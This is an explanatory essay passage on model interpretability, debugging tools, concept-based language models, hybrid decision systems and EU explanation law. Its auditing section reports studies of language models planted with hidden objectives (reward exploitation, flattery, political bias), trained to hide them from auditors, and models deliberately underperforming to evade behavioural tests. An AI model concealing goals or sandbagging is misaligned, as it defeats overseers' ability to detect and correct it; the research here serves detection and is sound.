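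Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw images, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend each model for sale. They firmly rejected the models with wrong labels or reset weights, but mostly because the predictions were wrong. The maps had more influence on ratings of the model with the background bug, where most people noticed that the shading was misplaced. Even so, its median rating was 2 or 3 depending on the method, compared with 3 or 4 for a sound model, and some participants recommended the faulty model.

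People can check a dog's breed for themselves, but a loan officer can't tell from an application that a predicted default is wrong. Relying on predictions to find a model's faults would therefore work less well for loans. The researchers say they don't know whether people would use the maps more in a task they know nothing about.

### A hospital tag that nobody suspects

Unlike the researchers in the bird and dog experiment, an engineer who receives a finished model usually doesn't know which fault to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested that situation in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

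They used three spurious signals: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of stripes, and a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, where the task was to estimate the age of the bones, they added a signal to every training image of a child before puberty. A network could then learn that the tag means "before puberty". To check that it had, they calculated a spurious score. They took images that had no tag and that the network had put in some other class, added the tag, and counted how many switched:

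spurious score = images that switch to "before puberty" / images tested

If 900 of 1,000 images switch, the score is 0.9. The researchers counted a model as faulty if it scored above 0.85 for any signal, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

They then defined three measures of a tool's reliability, plus a variant of the third. Each is a similarity between two maps. These are the results for the tag in hand X-rays, for the plain slope of the network and for Guided Backpropagation:

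| Measure | Maps compared | Slope | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Faulty model on a tagged image, and an ideal map that shades only the tag | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | Faulty and normal models on an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | Faulty and normal models on a tagged image | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| False alarm (variant) | Normal model on a tagged image, and the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.61 |

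A good tool scores high on the first row and low on the others. Guided Backpropagation had the best score for the known tag but the worst for the rest. The variant in the last row is the most worrying, because the normal model does not use the tag, so its map should not shade it. For the dog photographs, the slope method scored 0.71 with the faulty model and 0.76 with the normal one, so an engineer who saw the tag highlighted could not have told whether the model used it.

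The second row represents the case of an engineer who has no tagged images. Adebayo and colleagues count a similarity of 0.37 as weak, so the two models' slope maps differed on ordinary X-rays. But an engineer with only the faulty model has no other maps to compare with, and the faulty model's maps don't point to a tag that isn't in the picture.

Two other kinds of tool had the same limitation. One, concept activation, tests whether a concept the user specifies, such as "hospital tag", affects the output. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, with fewer false alarms than the maps, but it missed the blur. The other ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. It returned more tagged images for the faulty model, but only if the user started from a tagged image.

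The researchers also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. They warned only some participants about possible spurious signals. Participants who saw no explanation gave the faulty model a median recommendation of 4 out of 5, whether or not they had been warned. Among those who had not been warned, each tool lowered the median to 3, which indicates doubt rather than rejection, but people who saw influential training images also gave the normal model a median of 3. Only the group that had both the warning and concept activation rejected the faulty model, with a median of 2.

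These tools could confirm a visible fault that someone already suspected, but they didn't reveal an unsuspected one. The finding applies to strong faults, and to the methods and image classifiers of the time. A network that switched its answer for half of the tagged images would have counted as neither faulty nor normal under the study's cut-offs, so the results don't show how well a tool would handle it.

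### Hiding objects one at a time

A program can test every candidate fault, so nobody has to suspect a particular one first. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) did this in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* for a classifier that detects objects in everyday photographs. For each pair of objects, their program hides one and counts how often the model changes its answer about the other.

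When a debugging program hid the people in photographs of tennis rackets, the model changed its answer about the racket 63% of the time. Nobody had deliberately introduced this reliance on people. The model found 86.6% of rackets in photographs with people but only 41.2% in photographs without them. For one photograph, a map of the important pixels suggested that the model wasn't relying on the person, but it no longer detected the racket once the person was removed.

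This method needs someone to have outlined and labelled every object in advance, so it would have missed a hospital tag that nobody had labelled. A person also has to decide which of the listed patterns are spurious, since one object may be good evidence of another.

### Blind audits of language models

More recent tests hide the fault from the investigators, the condition under which the tools failed in 2022. Amodei said only that more than one team had found the flaw planted in Anthropic's exercise. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams in the company's 2025 auditing game detected the model's hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true detection rate of anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

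Human teams can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent. They planted 14 behaviours, such as always flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, in separate versions of a language model with 70 billion weights. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

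The agent could always chat with the model, and in most tests it had one other tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. The agent did 16 runs on each model with each tool.

| Addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with varied prompts | 58.0% |
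| Having the model write the user's next message, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Writing the first words of the model's answer, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's internal state towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. A second language model supplied their varied prompts, and without its help the tools did no better than ordinary chat.

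Tools that look inside the model had mixed results. For models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Using a sparse autoencoder, the method Anthropic used to map concepts inside a network, the agent found a model's hidden scepticism about AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 by chat alone. With each of two input-and-output tools, the agent found it in 15 of 16.

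The agent's success depended as much on how the researchers had planted the behaviour as on which tool it used. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The lender in the earlier example needed a tool that finds at least a third of faults. The best tools here would meet that standard on average, but not on the hardest models.

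A tool could also produce useful evidence without helping the agent. The agent never used the plain text-continuation tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The honesty tool made models confess to misconduct they had not learned, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. When the autoencoder picked out features about competitive programming in a model that cheats on programming tests, the agent kept asking general coding questions. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which was well behind the best models by late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help.

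These are only detection rates. An agent that made one correct guess and nine wrong ones received full credit, and all 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often a tool would wrongly flag a sound model. None of these tools is fully verified.

### Race and gender in hiring models

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied a fault that nobody had planted. They gave language models real résumés, changing only the names to suggest Black or white, male or female applicants, and asked the models to decide whom to interview. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate.

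With simple prompts, the models treated the groups almost equally. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, always in favour of Black over white and female over male applicants. The gap for one open model, Mistral Small, rose from 2% to 11%. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6% to 9% when the prompt included a description of Meta's culture and they answered only yes or no. Removing the phrases about diversity from that description made little difference.

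Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap in that setting, but the gap returned when the researchers added the top-10% rule. Inspecting the models' reasoning did not expose it, because keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender. In a separate test of Claude 4 Sonnet, the model's decision on 63 résumés changed with the name, and its reasoning never mentioned this.

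To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks changed the models' internal calculations. At each layer, a language model represents the text as a long list of numbers, which we can think of as a point in space. The researchers averaged the points for texts about white people and for texts about Black people. The line between the two averages gives a direction u that tracks race. While the model reads a résumé, the fix replaces each point v with

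v′ = v − (v·u − b) × u

Here v·u is the point's position along the race direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If white applicants average 4 on this scale and Black applicants average −2, then b is 1, and the fix moves everyone to 1 while leaving the rest of the information in v unchanged. The researchers did the same for gender.

In four open models, the fix brought the gaps below 2.5% in every test, and usually below 1%. The researchers had found the directions using short invented scenarios, but the fix also worked on real résumés, with different companies and with the top-10% rule. It worked even when the only signal of race was membership of a college's alumni network. That test compared two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, with Georgetown and Emory.

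The fix lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 0.5 points for two of the models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the others. In settings that had shown no bias, it changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8%. These figures don't measure whether the models still picked the best candidates. The tests covered only two racial groups and two genders, and usually left out job descriptions. An employer that rents a commercial model can't apply the fix, because doing so requires access to the model's internals.

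This is good evidence that looking inside a model can help repair it. But the researchers found the bias by swapping names, and they had to know that race and gender were the problem before they could look for the directions. Earlier studies also swapped names, but they used simpler prompts that made the models look fair.

### Proving that certain inputs are enough

Some tools produce a proof, so there is no detection rate to estimate. They look for a set of inputs that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are. Let x be the applicant's inputs, S a set of them, and Ω the range of cases under consideration. S is sufficient if

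decision(x′) = decision(x) for every x′ in Ω that has the same values as x on S

A set of inputs S is minimal if removing any input from it would break the guarantee. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) points out that one decision can have several minimal sets.

A proof that a fact is sufficient for a decision means little unless it states the range it covers. The earlier loan formula, 50 + 8 × missed payments − 2 × years in the job, leads to refusal above 60. An applicant with three missed payments scores 74 minus two points for each year in the job. If Ω includes only people with up to six years in a job, the score is at least 62, so three missed payments are sufficient for a refusal. If Ω extends to seven years, the score can fall to 60, and three missed payments no longer guarantee a refusal.

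For a neural network, a program translates the network into a long logical formula, and a solver searches for a case in Ω that keeps the values in S but gets a different decision. If the solver proves that no such case exists, S is sufficient. This is hard because many of the network's internal units pass on a positive sum unchanged but turn a negative one into zero. The solver may have to consider both possibilities for each of these units, and 100 units have 2^100 combinations.

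The program also cannot rely on testing each input on its own and discarding those that seem not to matter. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with high debt or an irregular income, and an applicant has both. Fixing only one would not change the decision, but fixing both would lead to approval.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by adding up the largest effect each input in a batch could have on the decision. If the total is too small to change the decision, the program can safely discard the whole batch. On a small network that reads handwritten digits, the method took about 9 seconds per image and kept 225 of the 784 pixels on average. On a network that reads traffic signs, it took 7 seconds, compared with 185 for an earlier method, and kept slightly fewer pixels. The researchers also produced what they believe are the first such explanations for a ResNet, a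 deeper type of network, on small colour photographs.

The guarantees are narrow, and for the digits they cover only changes of up to 0.05 in each pixel's brightness. Few people would learn much from a list of 225 pixels. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) speeds up the search by starting from a simplified version of the network, and *Slice and Explain* (2026) does so by dividing up the range of cases, but both still describe scale as a major obstacle.

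Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, tested networks with 1 to 14 layers. Their method can fix chosen internal units in the state they have for the person being assessed, so the solver doesn't have to check both possible states. It adds the fixed states to the explanation as conditions, so the proof stays valid but may cover fewer cases. The explanations can also describe relationships between inputs, such as a limit on a weighted sum of two of them, but they are still large and need further processing before people can read them.

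Two of their datasets, on heart-attack risk and obesity, have 13 and 15 inputs, about as many as a simple loan application. Proofs are therefore most practical for small tables, where a transparent model is also most likely to be accurate enough. The language models in the audits have 70 billion weights, far more than any network in these studies.

For a lender with a small network, a solver could settle some complaints by proving that an applicant's debt and income were sufficient for the refusal, so no change of postcode within the range would have altered it. The proof applies only to that applicant and doesn't show that the refusal was right. A solver would just as readily prove that a history of asthma, with a few other inputs, is sufficient for a low predicted risk of death.

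### Planted faults and natural ones

A tool that finds planted faults may not find natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find, because the narrow training used to plant them changes a small and recognisable part of a model. Orgad, Barez and colleagues similarly complain in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that much research on the inner workings of models uses small models and simplified tasks.

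The difference could also go the other way. The audited models had learned to hide their behaviour, whereas a loan model that relies on a spurious signal has not learned to hide it. Finding out which effect is larger would require testing the same tools on natural faults confirmed by other means. Plumb and colleagues confirmed the tennis racket fault by comparing accuracy on images with and without people.

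Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that tracing a model's individual units and circuits will ever be a good way to find faults. They argue that compressing a terabyte-sized model into an explanation a person can hold in mind will lose the unusual cases, where the dangers often are. They also list methods that disappointed. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months tracing how a model with 70 billion weights did one task, and the units they identified worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and Google DeepMind gave such work lower priority in March 2025.

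Their claim that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" now looks too harsh, given the gains on some models in AuditBench. The hiring fix isn't evidence against their view, though, because it adjusts a pattern spread across many units, which is close to the approach they recommend instead.

### Whether testing behaviour is enough

If the best auditing tools work through inputs and outputs, a lender might skip the model's internals altogether, and the evidence often supports doing so. Swapping names exposed the hiring bias, and hiding the people in images exposed the fault with tennis rackets. Orgad and colleagues add that prompting and further training often work better than methods based on a language model's internals for changing what the model does.

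Behavioural tests can fail when a model acts differently while being tested. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an auditing game by Taylor and colleagues in which access to inputs and outputs was not enough to identify deliberately underperforming models. A boosted-tree credit model does not deliberately underperform, but its tests can still be unrepresentative, as the simple hiring prompts were.

The tester also has to choose the right feature to vary. Switching asthma on in the pneumonia network would have shown the predicted risk falling, but someone had to think of trying it. For a table with a few dozen columns, a computer can try every column and many of the pairs, and a doctor can check the results for effects that make no medical sense. A benefit claimant's letter has no fixed list of features, so the tester has to guess what in it might affect the model's output.

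## Building readable parts into large models

A network could turn a claimant's letter into a list of named features, such as "lost a job" or "moved house", and a short formula could then decide the claim from that list. A tester could work through this fixed list, although the network's step from letter to list would stay opaque. If designs like this work well enough, a welfare office may not have to choose between a short formula and a complete black box.

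*Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) describes two compromises for tables. A neural additive model replaces each curve of an additive model with a small neural network with one input. Anyone can still chart the curves, but the model can't capture effects that depend on several inputs together. Neural trees put a neural network at each branch point of a decision tree. Some of them predict better than boosted trees, but they are harder to read than an ordinary tree. Letters and scans need a different approach.

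### Comparing an image with stored examples

Rudin's answer for images, a network that compares parts of a picture with stored examples, is called a prototype network. One that identifies birds works in four steps:

1. Turn each patch of the photograph into a list of numbers.
2. Compare these lists with those of stored patches from training photographs, such as the head of a particular sparrow.
3. Keep the best match for each stored patch.
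4. For each species, multiply the similarities by fixed weights and add them up.

If a photograph matches the sparrow's head with a similarity of 3 and its wing with a similarity of 2, and both weights are 1, the photograph's score for "sparrow" is 5. A viewer can see which training images contributed to the prediction and by how much.

This could help with the hospital tags that debugging tools missed unless someone already suspected them. If a network relied on a tag, one of its stored patches might show it, and a doctor browsing the patches could notice. But an opaque network still produces the lists of numbers, so a viewer who thinks two patches look nothing alike can't find out why the network matched them.

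### Predicting named concepts first

Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, use names instead of examples. A network estimates how strongly each of several named concepts is present, and a simple formula turns those estimates into a prediction. Suppose a hospital scores arthritis from knee X-rays with

severity = 2 × bone spurs + 3 × narrowed joint

and treats anyone who scores above 2.5. For one patient, the network puts bone spurs at 0.7 and narrowing at 0.4, so the severity is 1.4 + 1.2 = 2.6. A doctor who looks at the X-ray and sees no spurs can set that value to 0. The severity falls to 1.2, and the patient avoids an unnecessary treatment.

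The doctor's check works only if the value for bone spurs measures bone spurs. During training, the network may also learn to adjust its concept values to make the final prediction more accurate, a problem researchers call concept leakage. If one clinic has sicker patients and prints a tag on its X-rays, the network can raise the value for spurs slightly whenever it detects the tag. Without the tag, this patient's value might have been 0.6 and the severity 2.4, just below the limit. The doctor would see only "bone spurs, 0.7".

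Training the concept detector separately, on concept labels alone, means that training no longer favors leaking extra information about the final prediction into the concept scores. It also exposes how rarely a fixed list of concepts covers everything in the input that matters for the prediction. Later designs therefore add a channel for information the named concepts leave out.

### Steerling-8B

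The company Guide Labs applied this approach to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe the model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Julius Adebayo, who led the tests of saliency maps on X-rays, supervised the project.

To build a list of concepts, Guide Labs first had another language model write short tags for 44 million passages of text, which produced about 14 million different tags. The researchers used k-means to group these into 80,000 clusters, discarded the incoherent ones, merged near-duplicates, and had a language model name the rest. The final list has 33,732 concepts, including 38 for references to demographic groups. A separate program then labelled the training text, about 1.5 trillion tokens, with these concepts.

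A language model normally computes a long list of numbers from the text so far and uses it to score every possible next token. Steerling-8B splits that list into parts before the scoring, so that

token's score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

The model learns another 101,196 concepts without labels during training. The residual is whatever neither set of concepts covers. The model multiplies each concept's fixed list of numbers by how strongly the concept is present, so the score breaks down further into contributions from individual concepts. After a later stage of training, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to any one score.

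Suppose a welfare office used such a model and the word "refuse" scored 6.0. The breakdown might be 2.5 from named concepts, 2.9 from unnamed ones and 0.6 from the residual. These numbers always add up to the score, because Guide Labs defines the residual as the remainder. One could split any language model's final score in the same way, so the breakdown is informative only if the residual is small and the names are right.

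To measure the residual, Madsen and colleagues add up the sizes of the three parts, ignoring their signs, and calculate the share that comes from concepts. In the example, that share is 5.4 / 6.0 = 90%. For Steerling-8B it averaged 87.6%, and 89.3% after the company trained the model to follow instructions. But the share counts named and unnamed concepts together. It would still be 90% if the named concepts had contributed only 0.4 and the unnamed ones 5.0, and the office would then know almost nothing about why the model preferred "refuse".

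Guide Labs tried removing the residual in a smaller model. Without it, the model's accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the version that had it, so the company kept the residual.

### Whether the names fit

A language model can produce a plausible name for a meaningless cluster, so Madsen and colleagues used nine human annotators to check the names. For each of 100 concepts, the researchers listed the words that were unusually common in passages with that label. The annotators saw only these words and wrote their own names for them. They judged the words to be a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and incoherent in 17%.

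Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing where each name came from. Guide Labs' names averaged 3.98, and names written by other annotators averaged 3.50. Decoys taken from similar concepts averaged 2.72 or less.

The machine-written names therefore seem at least as good as human ones, though 34 concepts are only 0.1% of the list. The study also tested whether a name fits the labelled text. But the model could have learned something different from the label, so the researchers had a language model compare each name in a random sample with the tokens whose scores the concept raises most. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, where 4 means the tokens mostly represent the concept and 3 means many are off-topic.

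Leakage is also still possible. Guide Labs penalises the model when its named and unnamed concepts carry overlapping information, but the penalty detects only linear relationships. By the company's own measure, the overlap nearly doubled after the model was trained to follow instructions. An employer that suppressed a concept for gender therefore could not assume that the model had stopped using gender, because unnamed concepts might carry the same information. The employer would still have to swap names on résumés and compare the results.

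Suppressing or amplifying a concept inside a model doesn't yet work much better than a written instruction. Guide Labs rated text for how strongly it expressed a chosen concept and how well it read. Amplifying the concept inside the finished base model gave a combined score of 1.15 out of 2, while describing the concept in the prompt gave 1.16 on an earlier version of the model.

### What the concept layer costs

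Steerling-8B's base version averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, roughly a tenth below the 57.8% average of six open models of similar size, though those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing. The gap was wider after instruction training, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, about a quarter below the 45.4% average of five comparable models. The comparison models all came out between 2023 and early 2025, and the best models of late 2026 are far ahead of them.

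The concept layer may not have caused the whole shortfall. Steerling-8B learned by filling in hidden words, and Madsen and colleagues found that they had hidden too many late in training, which lowered the model's scores on general knowledge. They had also included too little mathematics and code. Further training repaired some of this damage.

To isolate the cost of the layer, the researchers trained smaller models with and without it. They fitted a standard formula to the results:

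error = floor + A / (number of weights)^α + B / (amount of text)^β

The floor is the error that would remain with unlimited weights and text. The formula, fitted to the small models with concepts, predicted an error of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual figure was 2.72. The researchers conclude that the layer adds a small amount of error that stays the same as models grow. They also found that larger models identified concepts more accurately and relied less on the residual.

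The experiments support the prediction better than the conclusion about the concept layer's effect on performance. For models that write one token after another, the fitted floor was 1.19 with concepts and 1.86 without them, probably because the layer handicaps the smallest models and so makes the improvement with scale look steeper than it is. The layer makes up almost 90% of the weights in those models, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B. Taken literally, the fitted floors would mean that adding the layer to a large enough model improves it. The layer's effect on performance at full size is still unknown, because Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much computing as the largest budget in these experiments, and Guide Labs did not train a version of that size without the layer.

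### What "interpretable" means with 33,000 concepts

Nobody could work through Steerling-8B's calculations by hand, so it isn't simulatable in Lipton's sense. Its final step is decomposable to the extent that the concept names are accurate. The 32 layers before that step are an ordinary neural network, which nobody can follow. Madsen and colleagues accept this and promise only answers to specified questions about an output, not an understanding of every part of the model.

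If the concept "undeclared income" contributed most to a refusal, a welfare official could check whether the claimant's letter mentions such income, and the claimant could dispute it. If the letter doesn't mention any, neither could find out why the network detected it. The breakdown also covers only one token at a time. If the model wrote several paragraphs of reasoning before "refuse", the concepts behind that word might reflect little more than that reasoning.

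The company also uses Integrated Gradients to trace Steerling-8B's output back to the words of the prompt. Unlike the network in the deletion tests, Steerling-8B was trained throughout on text with hidden words, so the company starts the calculation from a hidden word. This is a better baseline than an arbitrary one, but the calculation also passes through mixtures of a hidden word and a real one, which never occurred in training. The proof that shares of credit like these can't reliably predict the effect of a change also applies.

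### Making the calculations themselves readable

OpenAI has tried to make the inside of a network readable, rather than only its last step. Seet and colleagues explain that this is hard in an ordinary network because the network has to represent more features than it has internal units, so each unit helps encode several unrelated concepts.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models in which most of the weights are zero, so each unit connects to only a few others. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same type of mark that opened it, they could then isolate the small group of units responsible and follow the steps. This comes closer to reading a model than Steerling-8B's breakdown does, because it covers the calculation as well as the result. But sparser weights made the models less capable, and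 they had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Steerling-8B has several hundred times as many weights, and assessing a benefit claim is much more complex than closing a quotation.

### Letting a black box take only the hard cases

A hybrid system leaves the black box as it is and uses it less often. A transparent model decides the cases it handles well and passes on the rest. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, reproduce an example trained on the Broward County records:

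- If the person has no prior offences and is 30 or older, predict no new offence.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than five priors and is aged 24 to 30, predict a new offence.
- Otherwise, if the person has one to three priors and is 30 or older, predict no new offence.
- Otherwise, use a random forest.

Anyone can check the decision for a 35-year-old defendant with two priors, but decisions for 20-year-olds always come from the random forest, whatever their record.

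The developer can choose how many cases the rules cover. Covering fewer cases may improve predictions, but those left to the black box are often borderline, and people may have the most reason to contest those results.

### Where readable rules cost more in kidney allocation

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off for kidneys from deceased donors. US hospitals failed to transplant nearly 30% of these kidneys in 2023. Organisations that recover kidneys normally offer them to patients in a fixed order of priority, and a kidney deteriorates while they search for a recipient. They can place it faster by offering it out of order, but this is unfair to the patients they skip.

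The researchers' models estimate the probability p that someone will accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. Keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the normal order has a cost of 1 in their calculation, and skipping patients unnecessarily has a cost of 0.5. The expected costs are then

normal order: 1 − p

out of order: 0.5 × p

These are equal when p is two thirds, so the system should keep to the normal order only above that point.

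Two readable models, a decision tree and a set of 80 rules taken from a random forest, each estimate p as a single figure and a range. Each model makes a recommendation only if its whole range falls on one side of two thirds. For one group of badly scarred kidneys with a poor overall quality score, the tree's range is 3% to 7%, so it recommends going out of order. For another group, with good quality scores but some scarring, the range is 49% to 71%, so the tree makes no recommendation. If only one model makes a recommendation, the system follows it. If neither does, or they disagree, the system in the study uses boosted trees to decide, though in practice a person could do so instead.

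On 21,574 test kidneys, the readable models decided 93.5% of cases. The system's average cost was 9.1% higher than if boosted trees had decided every case. Most of the increase came from a small part of the data:

| Readable models that made a recommendation | Share of kidneys | Average cost, readable rules | Average cost, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, and they agreed | 79.4% | 0.114 | 0.108 |
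| Only the tree | 7.8% | 0.287 | 0.224 |
| Only the rule set | 6.4% | 0.267 | 0.222 |
| Neither, or they disagreed | 6.5% | not used | 0.202 |

The middle two rows contain 14.2% of the kidneys but account for about two thirds of the extra cost. If the system passed those kidneys to the boosted trees as well, the extra cost would fall to about 3%, and readable rules would still decide 79% of cases. A reader could not have identified this option from a single accuracy figure for each model.

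The threshold also depends on the chosen weights. Someone who thought skipping patients was as bad as risking a kidney would set both weights to 1, which would lower the threshold from two thirds to one half. The researchers also measured success against past acceptances. The system flagged 70% of the better-quality kidneys that hospitals had discarded, and boosted trees flagged 76%, but nobody knows how many of the flagged kidneys a faster search would have placed.

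### Checking 113 rules instead of 21,574 decisions

Because the kidney models are readable, a reviewer can check each rule once instead of checking every decision. Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent try this by comparing 113 rules with medical research it had selected. The agent recommended keeping 62 rules, referring 43 to doctors and reversing eight.

Most of the reversals involved recently injured kidneys. One rule recommends going out of order for kidneys with a good quality score but high creatinine, a sign of injury. The agent cited studies in which transplants of injured kidneys lasted about as well as others, and proposed keeping these kidneys in the normal order.

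Reading the rule raised a question that measuring its accuracy could not have raised, as with the asthma rule in the pneumonia model. But the agent's proposal may be wrong. The rule predicts whether someone will accept the kidney, not whether the transplant will succeed. If surgeons still refuse injured kidneys, keeping one in the normal order could leave it unused. The researchers describe the audit as exploratory and say it needs a fuller clinical review.

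### Who gets a readable decision

In the rule list for Broward County, nobody under 24 can get a readable decision. Jabbar Zare and colleagues measured such gaps between groups by calculating the share of each group's cases that the rules decide, then subtracting the lowest share from the highest. If the rules decide 70% of women's cases and 40% of men's, the gap is 30 percentage points.

They tested four methods of building hybrid systems on the Broward records and two census datasets. For each method, they trained about 10,000 models on resampled data with different settings, and kept those that were nearly as accurate as a reference model. The share of cases decided by the rules differed substantially by age, sex or race in almost every setting. In several settings the gap came close to 1, meaning the rules decided nearly every case in one group and hardly any in another. The gaps were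 usually largest when the rules handled between a quarter and three quarters of all cases.

With one of the methods, the rules generally covered black defendants in Broward County less often than other defendants. A system could produce this result without using race, because the groups differ in age and prior offences, and the rules in the example above mostly cover older people with short records.

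Chance also affects who gets a readable decision. Two equally accurate systems may handle the same person differently, so a defendant's case might be decided by a rule in one and a random forest in the other. This happened most often when the rules and the black box handled similar shares of the cases.

The group gaps are easier to fix. The researchers changed two of the methods to reject any rule list with a gap above 0.05 in the training data. The gaps also shrank on new cases, while accuracy hardly changed and the lists grew only slightly. In many settings, the systems' predictions also became more equal. The change did not make individual assignments less arbitrary.

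To close these gaps, a developer has to know which group each person in the training data belongs to. Equal coverage also doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because coverage doesn't measure whether the decisions are right. In the kidney study, the readable rules made more serious mistakes than boosted trees on the cases where only one readable model made a recommendation. If a court extended its rules to more young defendants, those defendants could get more decisions they can read but also more wrong ones. The court would have to compare error rates before and after the change.

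## What the law says a person must be told

When a hybrid system passes a defendant's case to its random forest, the defendant gets no rule to read. The law doesn't forbid this kind of system for loans, where the rules are most detailed. European and American law both require a lender to explain a refusal or give reasons for it, but they let the lender choose the model, and neither contains anything like Rudin's proposed ban on black boxes.

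### Which decisions European law covers

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts some automated decisions. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three conditions for the article to apply: there must be a decision about a person, a machine must make it alone, and it must have legal effects or affect the person about as seriously. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as one example.

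A company may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person ask for a human to step in, give their point of view and contest the result. A lender can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee approve every score. European data protection authorities said in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful rather than token.

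Credit agencies seemed to have a better argument for avoiding the rules on automated decisions, since they only calculate scores and lenders decide what to do with them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that argument in December 2023, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA. It ruled that an agency that produces a score is itself taking an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Suppose an agency gives the refused applicant a score of 66, and a bank turns down everyone above 60. Without that ruling, the agency could say that the bank had made the decision, and the bank could say that it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

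Article 15 lets people who are subject to such decisions ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years over what that meant. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) describes rulings in Amsterdam and Austria under which a company only had to disclose how much each factor counts across all cases. Under those rulings, a lender could have told our applicant that payment history matters most in general, without explaining why it refused the application.

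### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) largely settled the argument. A mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her finances as too weak. When she asked how it had reached that assessment, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

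An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. That ruling was final, but the agency supplied nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the agency had already complied. CK went back to court. This time the judges appointed an expert, who said the agency should disclose at least:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex
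- the formula
- the value CK received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so she could check the answer.

This would have come close to publishing the model. The CJEU, whose advice the Vienna court sought, held instead that people in CK's position have a real right to an explanation of both how the system works and their own result. The company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, concisely and in plain language. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard.

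A transparent model therefore doesn't satisfy the GDPR by itself. Forty EBM curves would be a poor answer to CK, although the agency could use them to write a good one. But the CJEU also held that complexity does not release a company from its duty to explain. The GDPR thus favours transparent models only indirectly, because a lender that can't describe in plain terms what its neural network did with someone's data has to find a better explanation or a different model.

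The words "actually applied" may matter most for post-hoc explanations. If the agency had used one calculation and described another to CK, it would have to explain the one it used. A simple stand-in that reaches the same output in a different way arguably has the same defect, because it describes a procedure that nobody applied. The judgment doesn't discuss such methods, so this reading is untested.

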